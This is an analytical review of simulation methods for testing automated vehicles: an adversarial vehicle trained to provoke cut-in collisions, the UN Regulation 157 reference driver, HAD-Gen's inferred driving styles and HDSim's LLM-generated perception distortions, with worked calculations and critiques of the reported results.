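Here r is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps r between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further gain. "Recurrent" means that the network keeps information from earlier moments.

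The reward includes terms for causing a collision, staying near the target path, keeping the acceleration steady and resembling a path from GA-SeqGAN. Collisions apparently have the largest weight, 50, and resemblance the next largest, 5. The attack begins when the time to collision with another vehicle falls below 2.5 seconds, so here too the designers choose how close the vehicles are to colliding when the attack starts.

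The trained network outputs a series of waypoints, and model predictive control turns them into driving. At each moment, the controller looks five steps ahead and finds the acceleration and steering commands that minimise

J = Σ [(s − w)ᵀV(s − w) + uᵀWu]

where s is the predicted state of the car, w the waypoint and u the commands. V and W set the balance between following the waypoints closely and steering gently. The controller also respects limits on the car's state, on the commands and on how quickly they change. The car carries out only the first command before the controller calculates again. In a published example from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the acceleration stayed between 0 and 3 m/s² and the car turned smoothly. Without the controller, both acceleration and direction were erratic. This makes the motion physically possible, but a person might still never drive that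 way.

When the reward included resemblance to the learned path, the background vehicle stayed closer to that path and reached low TTCs more often in 100 trials. It also caused collisions in a larger share of runs than grid search, random sampling, manual design or an earlier learning method did. Xiong and colleagues published the collision rates only as a bar chart, without the numbers, and left trials against state-of-the-art driving software to future work. The chart therefore shows that the vehicle is good at hitting simulated traffic, which may be easy to hit, and it doesn't separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

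The measure of resemblance is weak as well. For two lists of values f and g, cosine similarity is

Σfg / (√Σf² × √Σg²)

The similarity formula ignores scale, so two cars score a perfect 1 even if one moves exactly half as far sideways as the other at every moment. Differences in abruptness also barely affect the score. Suppose two cars follow the fifth-degree polynomial used earlier, one changing lane in two seconds and the other in six. After two seconds the first has moved 3.5 metres sideways and the second only 0.7 metres, but the similarity of their sideways positions up to then is 0.95. The reward for staying near the target path should partly correct for this, but the similarity score alone isn't enough to establish that the vehicle drives like a person in an emergency.

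### Is a two-second lane change an emergency?

Both teams treat lane changes under 2 seconds as emergencies. Zhao and colleagues took this limit from a study of drivers who steered into another lane in emergencies. Even if emergency lane changes are usually that short, other lane changes may be too. By this rule, 29% of the lane changes in their NGSIM data were emergencies, which is hard to believe for everyday traffic.

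The recordings may not show whole lane changes. A car that moves 3.5 metres sideways in 2 seconds, starting and finishing straight, needs a root mean square sideways acceleration of at least 3 m/s². Zhao and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.51 m/s² around a mean close to zero, so many of the 511 recordings probably show only the middle of ordinary lane changes. During a calm six-second lane change, a car 1.8 metres wide straddles the lane marking for only about 1.7 seconds. If only the crossing is timed, this lane change is also classed as an emergency.

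The highD examples raise a similar doubt. Li, Yang and Pan found no car that changed lane in less than 3.6 seconds at one highD site, so Xiong and colleagues must have used a much narrower definition of duration or timed the recordings wrongly. They give the interval between frames as 0.025 seconds, but highD has 25 frames a second, which makes the interval 0.04 seconds. If their program used the wrong figure, it would have counted a 3.2-second lane change as a 2-second one. The 0.025 could also be a misprint.

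It would be better to select lane changes by a direct measure of danger, such as the time to collision with a braking vehicle ahead or the gap left to the vehicle behind. Lüttner and colleagues found no correlation between the duration of a lane change and any of their measures of criticality, so selecting by duration may miss most of the dangerous lane changes.

### Which cut-ins should a vehicle survive?

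A generator can always shrink the gap until no vehicle could avoid the collision, so a test needs a limit. UN Regulation 157 requires a vehicle to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, bases the limit on a simulated "competent and careful human driver". An annex offers two models of this driver as guidance. The first deals with a cut-in in four steps:

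1. The driver notices the cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. If the TTC is below 2 seconds, the driver starts to brake 0.75 seconds later.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

A cut-in counts as unpreventable if this driver would crash. According to the annex, an automated vehicle may still be able to avoid some of these collisions.

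The model can be applied to the 1.8-second lane change above, in which the tested vehicle starts 8.7 metres behind and closes at 10.2 m/s. In the table, the car is assumed to follow the polynomial across a lane 3.5 metres wide.

| Time | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car starts to move over | 8.7 m |
| 0.46 s | The reference driver notices | 4.1 m |
| 0.85 s | The tested vehicle draws level with the car's rear bumper | 0 m |
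| 0.86 s | The driver has judged the risk | – |
| 1.61 s | The driver would start to brake | – |

The cars collide about 0.7 seconds before the reference driver touches the brake. The shape of the path hardly matters, because the driver needs 1.15 seconds to start braking after noticing the lane change, and under the placement formula the gap always closes in less than 1 second. If the 50,000 scenarios follow the formula as printed, this driver could not prevent a collision in any of them. Zhao and colleagues call their scenarios avoidable in theory, which is true only for a vehicle that brakes hard at the first instant of sideways movement, before it could detect that a lane change had begun.

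The regulation's TTC threshold gives the same result. It applies when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the marking, which happens here after 0.73 seconds. If the tested vehicle hasn't braked, its TTC is then 0.12 seconds, far below the threshold of 1.2 seconds. The rule also assumes that the car cutting in holds its speed, so it doesn't cover an attacker that accelerates in response to others, as Xiong and colleagues' does.

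The same lane change would be just preventable if the tested vehicle started about 26 metres behind. The gap would shrink by 16.4 metres before the reference driver brakes, 5.7 metres while the braking builds up and 4.1 metres at full braking. Cut-ins slightly beyond this distance are the most useful for a pass-or-fail test. Closer ones can still show how much a vehicle slows before an unavoidable impact. Crash rates can't be calculated from either kind, because neither system estimates how often such cut-ins occur, which importance sampling requires.

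### How the reference driver compares with people

The limit is only as good as the reference driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both of the regulation's models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving. In each one, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video and radar, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

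The first model crashed in three of the events. It braked in 34, typically half a second later than the human driver had. The three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly, and they happened because the model's delays are fixed. Its driver takes 1.15 seconds to respond whether the other car moves over slowly or quickly, whereas people probably respond faster when the situation is more urgent. In 63% of the events, the human driver braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane.

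The second model predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 6 m/s². It avoided every crash, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds before the human driver did, and in one event it reacted to a car two lanes away. Under a standard based on this model, an automated vehicle could be blamed for collisions that a careful person would not have avoided.

Three crashes are not many, and the sample is biased. The original study identified near-crashes largely by hard braking, so it would have missed drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were average or slightly worse, which makes the first model's late braking more worrying.

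The draft of the UN's first global rules for fully automated vehicles used the same standard, requiring vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the UN adopted the rules in June 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Regulators still have to decide how quickly to assume such a driver reacts.

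Each of the regulation's models represents one driver who always responds in the same way. This keeps the limit the same for every manufacturer, but it doesn't show how many real drivers would have avoided a collision. At a closing speed of 10.2 m/s, someone who brakes half a second earlier than the first model needs 5 metres less room. In the example, cut-ins that start 21 to 26 metres ahead would count as unpreventable, although a driver with the typical timing in Olleja and colleagues' sample could avoid them by braking as hard as the model does.

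## HAD-Gen: a separate driving policy for each style

Xiong and colleagues' background vehicle reacts to the traffic around it, but it learns to cause collisions. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from RADE's, presents background vehicles that also react but drive more as people ordinarily do. Each vehicle follows a policy, a neural network that takes the current traffic situation as input and sets the vehicle's acceleration and steering. The policy determines when the vehicle changes lane, which gap it enters and what path it takes, whereas Transfusor generates only the path.

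HAD-Gen has a cautious, a normal and an aggressive policy. The team made them in four stages:

1. Sort recorded drivers into three groups by how much time they spend at each level of risk.
2. Infer a reward function for each group, a formula for what its drivers seem to want.
3. Train a policy for each group on the recordings, using its reward function.
4. Fill a simulated motorway with copies of the policy and train them together.

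### Sorting drivers by risk

The recordings come from a data set of 30 hours of drone video from 12 places on German motorways, as described by Spannaus, Zechel and Lenz in *AUTOMATUM DATA*. Wang and colleagues used 13 recordings of one site, 11 for training and two for testing, so the test recordings show new traffic on the same stretch of road. Each recording lasts 10 to 18 minutes, according to the documentation from AUTOMATUM DATA, so the 13 together last between two and four hours.

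At each moment, the program rates a vehicle's risk as low, medium or high from its time headway and the inverse of its TTC, both measured to the vehicle ahead. It then calculates the share of time the vehicle spends at each level. A car in view for 15 seconds, with 5 at low risk, 9 at medium and 1 at high, gets the shares 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07. The k-means clustering algorithm then sorts vehicles with similar shares into three groups. It classed 7,776 vehicles as normal, 2,297 as cautious and 7 as aggressive.

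These shares depend on the traffic as well as the driver. Someone with an empty road ahead spends the whole recording at low risk, even if they would follow closely in heavy traffic. The ratings also ignore the vehicle behind, so a driver with a clear lane ahead looks cautious even when they pull out just in front of a fast car.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Xiong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. The difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

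Their method describes each trajectory ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as speed and headway, and gives each feature a weight θ. The reward is the weighted sum θ·f(ζ), and the probability that a driver chooses the trajectory is

P(ζ) = e^(θ·f(ζ)) / Σ e^(θ·f(ζ′))

where the sum runs over all the trajectories the driver could have chosen. Of all the distributions whose average features match the recordings, this one has the maximum entropy, which means that it assumes no further preferences. HAD-Gen approximates the sum with a limited number of candidate trajectories, built from polynomials like those used for MOBIL's lane changes.

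Suppose a driver behind a lorry can either stay there or cut in ahead of a faster car. In this invented example, the features are speed and risk from behind, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting weights are 2 for speed and −1 for risk.

| Trajectory | Speed | Risk from behind | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 | 45% |
| Cut in | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3 | 55% |

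The probability of cutting in is e^1.3 / (e^1.1 + e^1.3) = 0.55. Training compares the features of the recorded trajectory with their averages under the model's probabilities, which are 0.765 for speed and 0.32 for risk. If the recorded driver cut in, the differences are 0.9 − 0.765 = 0.135 for speed and 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18 for risk. Adding these to the weights gives 2.135 and −0.82, which raises the probability of cutting in to 0.58. Training repeats this until the averages match the recorded features.

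### Why one reward gives an average driver

Suppose that 90% of drivers cut in on 10% of occasions and the other 10% do so on 90% of occasions. Across all drivers, the average rate of cutting in is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. A single reward function fitted to everyone matches the average features when the probability of cutting in is 18%, so training stops there. Every simulated driver then cuts in 18% of the time, which no real driver in the example does. The chance that a randomly chosen driver cuts in on two occasions in a row falls from 9% among the real drivers to 3% among the simulated ones.

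Real recordings give some support for separate rewards. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a separate reward function to each of 100 vehicles in the NGSIM data, and one shared function. For each five-second segment, they took the model's three most likely trajectories and measured how far the closest one ended from the car's real position. The average error was 2.07 metres with separate rewards and 2.68 metres with the shared one.

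Some of the personal rewards' advantage probably comes from how Huang and colleagues divided the data. They cut each vehicle's 50 to 70 seconds of driving into 50 five-second pieces, so the pieces must overlap, with a new one starting about every second. They trained on 35 pieces picked at random and tested on the other 15. Nearly every test piece therefore overlaps with training pieces from the same car, which helps a personal reward much more than a shared one.

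HAD-Gen uses one reward for each of three groups of drivers, a compromise between a single reward for everyone and a separate reward for each driver. Drivers in the same group still share a reward, so the method models three average drivers instead of one.

### From rewards to policies

In HAD-Gen, a policy receives 34 numbers. Four describe its own speed, heading and distance to the lane markings on each side, and the rest describe up to six nearby vehicles. It first learns from the recordings alone, without a simulator. A second network estimates Q, the total future reward of an action a in situation s, and training maximises

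λQ(s, a) − (a − recorded action)²

The second term keeps the policy close to what the recorded drivers did, because estimates of Q are unreliable for actions that none of them took.

The policy then drives in simulation, where its mistakes have consequences. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. Every vehicle uses the same policy but acts only on its own observations, and the policy learns from the experience of all of them. As the policy improves, every vehicle's behavior changes at once, so each must keep adapting to the others.

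Huang and colleagues did not show that their own reward function could be used this way. It only ranks ready-made candidate trajectories, all smooth and five seconds long. They warn that it may not work as a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy can find high-scoring behaviour that was never among the candidates.

### Results on the held-out recordings

For the main test, Wang and colleagues had one policy control every vehicle in the two held-out recordings. A vehicle reaches its goal if it drives the length of the mapped road and leaves at the end. The table gives the results for the normal policy.

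| Training method | Reach goal | Leave road | Collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 26.21% | 62.57% | 11.17% |
| Learning from recordings with the inferred reward | 0.96% | 98.18% | 0.81% |
| Simulation, one learner in recorded traffic | 62.96% | 28.05% | 8.94% |
| The same, after pre-training on recordings | 63.80% | 22.81% | 13.34% |
| HAD-Gen: pre-training, then all vehicles together | 90.96% | 2.08% | 6.91% |

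Copying recorded driving fails because small errors build up. SeqGAN reduces this problem by also training on its own output. Pre-training alone does even worse than copying. Wang and colleagues explain that the inferred reward doesn't penalize crashing or leaving the road, and that the recordings lack the near-misses from which a policy could learn to avoid either.

Training all the vehicles together raised the share that reached their goal by 27 percentage points compared with training in recorded traffic, where the other cars followed their original paths until they came too close to the learner and the IDM took over. But some of this gain may come from familiarity, because the test filled the road with copies of a single policy, and only the jointly trained policy had been trained under those conditions.

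The value of pre-training is also uncertain. It made almost no difference to how often vehicles reached their goals in recorded traffic, and the team reports no results for joint training without it.

A tested vehicle would be unfamiliar to all of these policies. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, measured how unfamiliar traffic affects a driving program trained among copies of itself. On difficult scenes, mostly in cities, it scored 59 out of 100 in traffic trained the same way, 45 among IDM vehicles and 37 in replayed traffic. A rule-based program without such training scored 29, 24 and 21 in the same three conditions, so part of the drop comes from harder traffic. The rest of the drop suggests that HAD-Gen's policies might misjudge a tested vehicle that brakes or yields differently from their copies.

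### How closely the traffic matches people

To compare simulated traffic with the recordings, Wang and colleagues started every vehicle where the real one had been and kept the recorded proportions of the three styles. They measured the difference between the distributions using the Hellinger distance and a similar measure. Both measures were below 0.1 for minimum distance to other vehicles, time headway and inverse TTC, but for speed the Hellinger distance was 0.37 and the other measure was 0.35. Yan and colleagues' adjusted traffic had a Hellinger distance of 0.15 for speed, though they used different recordings.

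The distribution of simulated speeds peaks at about 40 m/s (144 km/h), and that of recorded speeds at about 35 m/s (126 km/h). Wang and colleagues consider this difference acceptable because motorway speeds vary widely, but the recorded distribution already includes that variation. If all the background vehicles are 5 m/s too fast, the gaps between them can still look right, but the error matters for a tested vehicle that keeps to 130 km/h (36 m/s). A car that cuts in at 35 m/s is slightly slower than the tested vehicle, so the gap closes, whereas one at 40 m/s pulls away and is much easier to handle.

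The good match on headway and TTC covers all driving, most of which is following another vehicle. The team did not compare how long lane changes took or what gaps drivers accepted. Headways close to zero were more common in simulation than in the recordings, which the team links to occasional high-risk situations or collisions.

### What seven vehicles can support

The aggressive policy is based on 7 of 10,080 vehicles. The comparison with the recordings kept this proportion, so it included about one aggressive vehicle for every two recordings. Its results are therefore almost no evidence of whether the aggressive policy drives like an aggressive person.

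The seven may not be aggressive drivers. The drone records each one only while it is in view, and a driver also has a short headway for a few seconds after another car cuts in. The team also chose the number of groups in advance, as Chung and colleagues did with their two groups.

The inferred weights show that the data do little to constrain this group. The table lists five of the ten weights. A positive weight means the reward rises with the feature.

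| Feature | Cautious | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −2.86 | −1.36 | −4.41 |
| Sideways acceleration | 2.90 | 4.49 | 10.10 |
| Forward jerk | −2.82 | −3.28 | 6.19 |
| Distance from lane centre | 1.98 | 1.38 | 7.46 |
| Headway to vehicle ahead | 0.17 | −0.52 | −1.30 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the aggressive weights as a preference for abrupt lane changes and short headways. This sounds plausible, but the same reading implies that aggressive drivers dislike speed more than other drivers do, and that even cautious drivers like sideways acceleration. The preference for sideways acceleration may come from comparing perfectly smooth candidate trajectories with recordings that contain noise and the wandering of real cars. The fit may reward sideways acceleration just to make the recorded paths more likely under the model. Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in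 jerk and replaced each recorded path with a fitted polynomial before training, a step *HAD-Gen* does not describe.

The aggressive group's weights are also much larger, with a square root of the sum of all ten squared weights of 17.5, compared with 6.6 for both the normal and the cautious group. Strong preferences could cause this, but so could a small sample. If the only recorded driver in the lorry example cut in, every round of training would raise the weights further, because the expected features would never quite match that recording. Huang and colleagues limit this growth by penalising large weights, but HAD-Gen's printed formula has no such penalty.

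Seven vehicles can supply enough driving to fit ten weights, since Huang and colleagues fitted a reward to a single car, but they can't show how aggressive drivers in general behave or how much they differ from each other. The cautious and normal styles have more data but are hard to tell apart. When a single policy controlled all the traffic, both had a median headway of around 2 seconds and a median minimum distance of about 50 metres. Only the aggressive policy drove noticeably closer, so the main contrast available to a tester comes from the group with the least data.

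### Collisions that nobody intended

A collision rate of 6.91% is very high for a short stretch of motorway. Even if every vehicle drove a full kilometre, and each collision involved two vehicles, there would be one collision every 29 kilometres. Human drivers in San Francisco crash once every 24,800 kilometres, according to a figure cited in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025).

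Such traffic can obscure the result of a safety test. Suppose a tested vehicle replaces one background car, and the others hit it as often as they hit each other. About 3.5% of its drives would then end in a collision that another car caused. If its own software causes a collision in one drive in 1,000, then other cars cause 35 of every 36 collisions, and engineers have to examine every collision to find the software's failures.

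Sorting collisions by which vehicles were involved removes some of this noise. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a benchmark with learned background traffic, counts crashes among background vehicles separately from crashes involving the tested vehicle. Separate counts don't help when two cars collide for no realistic reason and the tested vehicle brakes hard behind them. Testers also can't delete every run with a crash, because some may contain the dangerous but realistic cut-ins needed for the test.

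Joint training can produce far more reliable drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues' drivers reached 99.81% of their goals in 10,000 unseen scenes, with 0.44% of vehicles colliding and 0.31% leaving the road. The scenes last only nine seconds and come from Waymo's recordings, so these rates are not directly comparable with HAD-Gen's. The reward was also much simpler. It gave 1 point for reaching the goal, subtracted 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and did not encourage human driving styles. Adding explicit penalties like these to HAD-Gen's inferred rewards might reduce its crashes, but penalties that are too strong could also remove the short gaps that distinguish aggressive drivers.

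HAD-Gen's driving styles currently fail in different ways. Among jointly trained vehicles, 13.61% of aggressive vehicles collided, compared with 3.22% of cautious ones, but cautious vehicles left the road most often, at 11.62%. Human driving style doesn't explain why cautious drivers would leave a motorway more often than aggressive ones, so these departures are more likely to be faults in the policy.

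### Choosing the mix of drivers

HAD-Gen lets a tester change the mix of driving styles and repeat a run from the same starting positions. Each vehicle keeps its policy for the whole run, so an abrupt driver tends to stay abrupt while still responding to the tested vehicle. But seven vehicles are too few to establish the real share of aggressive drivers, which a tester would need to know to estimate the crash rate.

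Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network to produce different driving styles, instead of a separate policy for each. The network's inputs include the weights of its reward function, which the researchers varied throughout training. After training, a tester can set the weights to produce any style between cautious and aggressive. However, the researchers picked the weights by hand, whereas HAD-Gen is designed to infer them from how people drive.

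The results also show that the style label alone is a poor guide to how hard a test will be. All five driving programs tested scored lowest in cautious traffic and highest in aggressive traffic. A program scores zero unless its vehicle reaches the goal, so hesitant drivers who block the way may lower scores more than pushy ones do.

Other researchers want varied styles during training too. Rahmani and colleagues recommend a pool of different drivers so that policies don't all end up driving the same way. *MAPLE* (2026) gives up to eight reacting vehicles separate planners, such as an aggressive or a cautious one. Training HAD-Gen's three policies in mixed traffic would be a natural next step. Wang and colleagues themselves propose rewards that change with the situation, which would let a simulated driver be patient on an open road and pushy in a queue.

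## HDSim: what mixed driving styles do to test results

The results for HAD-Gen show how well its own policies drive, but not whether a tested vehicle does better or worse when driving styles change. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AETHER, examined this directly in *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests*. They built HDSim, a simulator of human drivers, and ran six driving programs in traffic with different styles. The styles changed the scores a great deal, but most of the programs did better in mixed traffic than in traffic where everyone was aggressive.

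### Changing what a driver perceives

Every background vehicle in HDSim runs the same driving policy, an existing neural network called Roach. Its input is a view of the road from above, with the lanes, the traffic lights and the other vehicles. HDSim alters this view before the policy receives it and leaves the policy itself alone. It creates a driver in four steps:

1. The tester chooses a personality (normal, aggressive or cautious), a physical state (normal, drunk or fatigued) and a level of attention (normal or distracted).
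2. A large language model writes a short description of such a driver and turns it into rules about perception. For an aggressive driver, vehicles ahead look farther away than they are. For a drunk one, straight lane markings look curved.
3. The language model turns the rules into code. According to an earlier version of the paper, *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025), it has 16 ready-made functions for changing the view and 62 handwritten scripts as examples.
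4. During the run, the code alters the view at every time step, and the policy chooses an action from what it receives.

Suppose the policy keeps a time headway of 1.6 seconds. If distances look 1.6 times as long as they are, it will settle at a real headway of 1.0 second. If they look two-thirds as long, it will settle at 2.4 seconds. Overestimating distances can also make a gap in the next lane look big enough to enter when it isn't.

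A driver's personality stays fixed for the whole run, the physical state changes from time to time, and distraction begins at random. HDSim can therefore represent both lasting differences between drivers and changes within one driver, whereas a vehicle in HAD-Gen keeps one policy throughout. After a crash, engineers can compare the background driver's altered view with the real one to see why it acted as it did. The method also needs no recordings of drunk drivers, which would be dangerous to collect.

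The drawback is that Li and colleagues don't use recordings to set the strength of each distortion. They rely on the language model's general knowledge and on preset limits. A tester could instead use measurements such as the three headways in the example, which are the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile that Chen and colleagues measured.

### How InterFuser scored in each kind of traffic

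The experiments took place in Town05, a map supplied with CARLA, with 30 background vehicles. Each program drove ten routes three times in each kind of traffic. The driving score follows the rules of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark. It is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty for a collision with another vehicle, for example, is 0.6, so a vehicle that completes its route scores 60 out of 100 with one such collision and 36 with two.

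Li and colleagues ran their most thorough tests on InterFuser, the strongest of the six programs. It scored a perfect 100 when all the background drivers were normal.

| Background drivers | Fall in driving score | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| All cautious | 21.9% | 100% |
| All distracted | 35.4% | 100% |
| All fatigued | 38.1% | 100% |
| All drunk | 52.3% | 61.2% |
| All aggressive | 54.5% | 100% |
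| All cautious and distracted | 48.3% | 86.2% |
| All fatigued and distracted | 60.0% | 89.0% |
| All aggressive and drunk | 64.7% | 100% |
| Mixed | 36.9% | 87.3% |

The results in aggressive and cautious traffic differ by 32.6 points, with the same tested program, map and number of vehicles. This is good evidence that driving style affects the result. A tester who used only normal drivers would have found no fault in InterFuser.

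The evidence about mixing styles is harder to interpret. The mixed traffic contained ten drivers from each of the last three uniform groups in the table: cautious and distracted, fatigued and distracted, and aggressive and drunk. Every driver in the mix was drunk, distracted or fatigued. InterFuser's score fell by 36.9% in the mixed traffic, less than in any of the three groups alone, where the average fall was 57.7%.

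Li and colleagues suggest that conflicting styles offset each other and make the traffic more balanced. A cautious driver might, for instance, leave the space that an aggressive one takes. Chance could also explain part of the difference. Each figure comes from 30 runs, and the paper gives no margins of error. If the scores of individual runs had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two averages would have a 95% margin of about 15 points. The gap between aggressive and cautious traffic would far exceed that margin, but the 17.6-point gap between aggressive and mixed traffic would only just exceed it.

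The same doubt applies to some odd results for combined traits. When all the drivers were both cautious and drunk, InterFuser's score fell by 14.7%, less than with either trait alone. Li and colleagues argue that drink can offset a cautious driver's heavy braking. That may be how the distortions work in HDSim, but it seems implausible for real drivers.

### The other five programs

The team tested the other programs in four kinds of traffic. The table gives their scores, calculated from the published starting scores and percentage falls, with the falls in brackets.

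| Program | All normal | All aggressive | All aggressive and drunk | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 100 | 45.5 (−54.5%) | 35.3 (−64.7%) | 63.1 (−36.9%) |
| TFPP | 90.6 | 43.9 (−51.6%) | 41.2 (−54.5%) | 64.1 (−29.2%) |
| AIM | 82.4 | 26.7 (−67.6%) | 30.3 (−63.2%) | 62.2 (−24.5%) |
| LMDrive | 19.8 | 15.5 (−21.9%) | 15.2 (−23.3%) | 15.5 (−21.7%) |
| VAD | 13.9 | 10.2 (−26.6%) | 9.3 (−33.1%) | 10.0 (−28.1%) |
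| ST-P3 | 5.6 | 3.5 (−37.1%) | 3.8 (−31.7%) | 4.1 (−25.9%) |

On average, the six scores fell by 43% in aggressive traffic and 28% in mixed traffic. TFPP and AIM did 20 and 36 points better in mixed traffic than in aggressive traffic, so InterFuser's result was probably not just chance. The two kinds of traffic were about equally hard for LMDrive and VAD.

Li and colleagues conclude that the three weaker programs perform more consistently across driving styles. A simpler explanation is that their scores were already low. In normal traffic, VAD completed only 35% of its routes and LMDrive 26%, so they had less opportunity to meet aggressive drivers. VAD's score fell by 26.6%, which was only 3.7 points, whereas InterFuser lost 54.5 points.

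The choice of traffic also affects how the best programs compare. In normal traffic, InterFuser leads AIM by 17.6 points. In mixed traffic, InterFuser, TFPP and AIM are within 2 points of each other, too close to rank. Among aggressive drivers, AIM is far behind the other two. A developer choosing between AIM and TFPP would see a modest difference in normal traffic, almost none in mixed traffic and a large one among aggressive drivers.

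### The "68% more failures" headline

According to the paper's abstract, HDSim helps reveal 68% more failures, while the earlier version has "up to 68%". Neither version includes the failure counts needed to calculate this figure. It appears to be the 67.6% drop in AIM's driving score among aggressive drivers, the largest drop in the results.

The percentage fall in a score can't be read as the percentage rise in failures. Under the Leaderboard's rules, a vehicle loses 64% of its score on a given route whether its collisions go from zero to two or from two to four. Collisions double in the second case, while the first has no defined percentage increase because it starts from zero. If the headline comes from AIM's result, it also describes one program in uniformly aggressive traffic. In the mixed traffic that the paper's title suggests, AIM's score fell by 24.5%.

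### A cut-in, and who was at fault

Li and colleagues describe three crashes in detail. In the first, an aggressive background driver suddenly cuts in front of the tested vehicle without giving way. The tested vehicle doesn't anticipate this, continues straight ahead and hits the other car. In the second, a fatigued driver reacts too late when the tested vehicle brakes abruptly, and runs into it. In the third, a distracted driver misses the early signs of danger and the tested vehicle fails to brake in time.

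The team matched each crash with a similar one in the files of NHTSA, the American road safety agency. This is reasonable evidence that such crashes happen, but three chosen examples can't show that they are as common in HDSim as on real roads. They also don't show whether the tested vehicle could have avoided the cut-in. To show this, the team would need to report the gap and closing speed and compare the vehicle's response with that of a reference driver, such as those in UN Regulation 157.

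Fault is harder to assign in the second crash. The tested vehicle's abrupt braking may have been a mistake, but the driver behind hit it because of a distortion HDSim had introduced. In AETHER, Li and colleagues found 200 collisions between vehicles under replay that were not the tested vehicle's fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. HDSim's published scores don't separate collisions by fault, so careless drivers hitting InterFuser could account for some of its 54.5% fall.

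Li and colleagues tried to rule out bad driving by the background vehicles as an explanation. They tested each type of driver on the routes in normal traffic. The normal driver scored 91.2, the cautious one 3.2 lower, the aggressive one 12.0 lower and the drunk one 12.6 lower, and all of them completed their routes. These drivers are therefore competent among normal ones. But in the main experiment, 30 aggressive or drunk drivers also had to react to each other, and the paper doesn't report how often they collided.

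### What a mix can reveal that a score hides

Two kinds of traffic can produce nearly the same score through different failures. InterFuser scored 61.9 among fatigued drivers and 63.1 in the mix of driving styles. It finished every route among the fatigued drivers, so it lost points there only through infractions. In the mix it completed only 87.3% of the distance. Dividing the score by that share gives about 72, so the infractions were probably milder there and unfinished routes caused much of the loss. An engineer would therefore look for different faults, perhaps late braking among the fatigued drivers and getting stuck behind hesitant traffic in the mix.

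A mix of driving styles can also create encounters that uniform traffic can't. Suppose an aggressive driver cuts in ahead of the tested vehicle while a distracted driver follows close behind it. Braking hard avoids the first car, but the second may then hit the tested vehicle from behind. The follower might react in time if all the drivers were aggressive but attentive, and the cut-in might never happen if they were all distracted but otherwise normal. One such crash would barely change a driving score averaged over ten routes, even if it exposed a serious fault.

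To find these cases, testers need to record the styles of the vehicles involved in each encounter, the gaps they left and the outcome. They could then calculate how often the tested vehicle fails when each type of driver cuts in. With realistic shares of each type, they could combine those rates into a rough estimate for real traffic. HDSim's equal thirds of impaired drivers are useful for provoking failures, but they don't resemble ordinary traffic. *CHARMS* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to control the shares, by generating traffic in which probability distributions determine how many vehicles have each driving style.

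The mixed traffic also differs from the all-normal traffic in two ways at once, because its drivers are both more varied and worse on average. The statistical argument that simulating only an average driver hides failures is just about variety, so testing it would require two kinds of traffic with the same average behaviour, one with identical drivers and one with drivers who vary around that average.

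### Do the simulated styles look human?

To check whether the styles resemble real ones, Li and colleagues asked five people with two to three years' driving experience to label 3,901 trajectories from INTERACTION, a public set of recorded traffic. The labels were aggressive, cautious, fatigued and distracted. The team trained three standard classification programs on the labelled recordings, then applied them to 900 simulated trajectories of each style. The result is an F1 score:

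F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For aggressive driving, P is the share of trajectories classed as aggressive that came from simulated aggressive drivers. R is the share of those drivers' trajectories that the program classed as aggressive. The table gives the average of the three programs, in per cent. It compares HDSim with CARLA's own style settings and with ProSim, a simulator that takes written instructions.

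| Style | CARLA | ProSim | HDSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 66.7 | 88.3 | 98.1 |
| Aggressive | 82.6 | 86.5 | 97.8 |
| Fatigued | – | 53.5 | 72.7 |
| Distracted | – | 0.0 | 45.0 |

Random guessing among four equally common styles would score about 25, so even the distracted drivers are somewhat recognisable. Drunk drivers have no score, although they made up a third of the mix and produced some of the largest falls in the main experiment.

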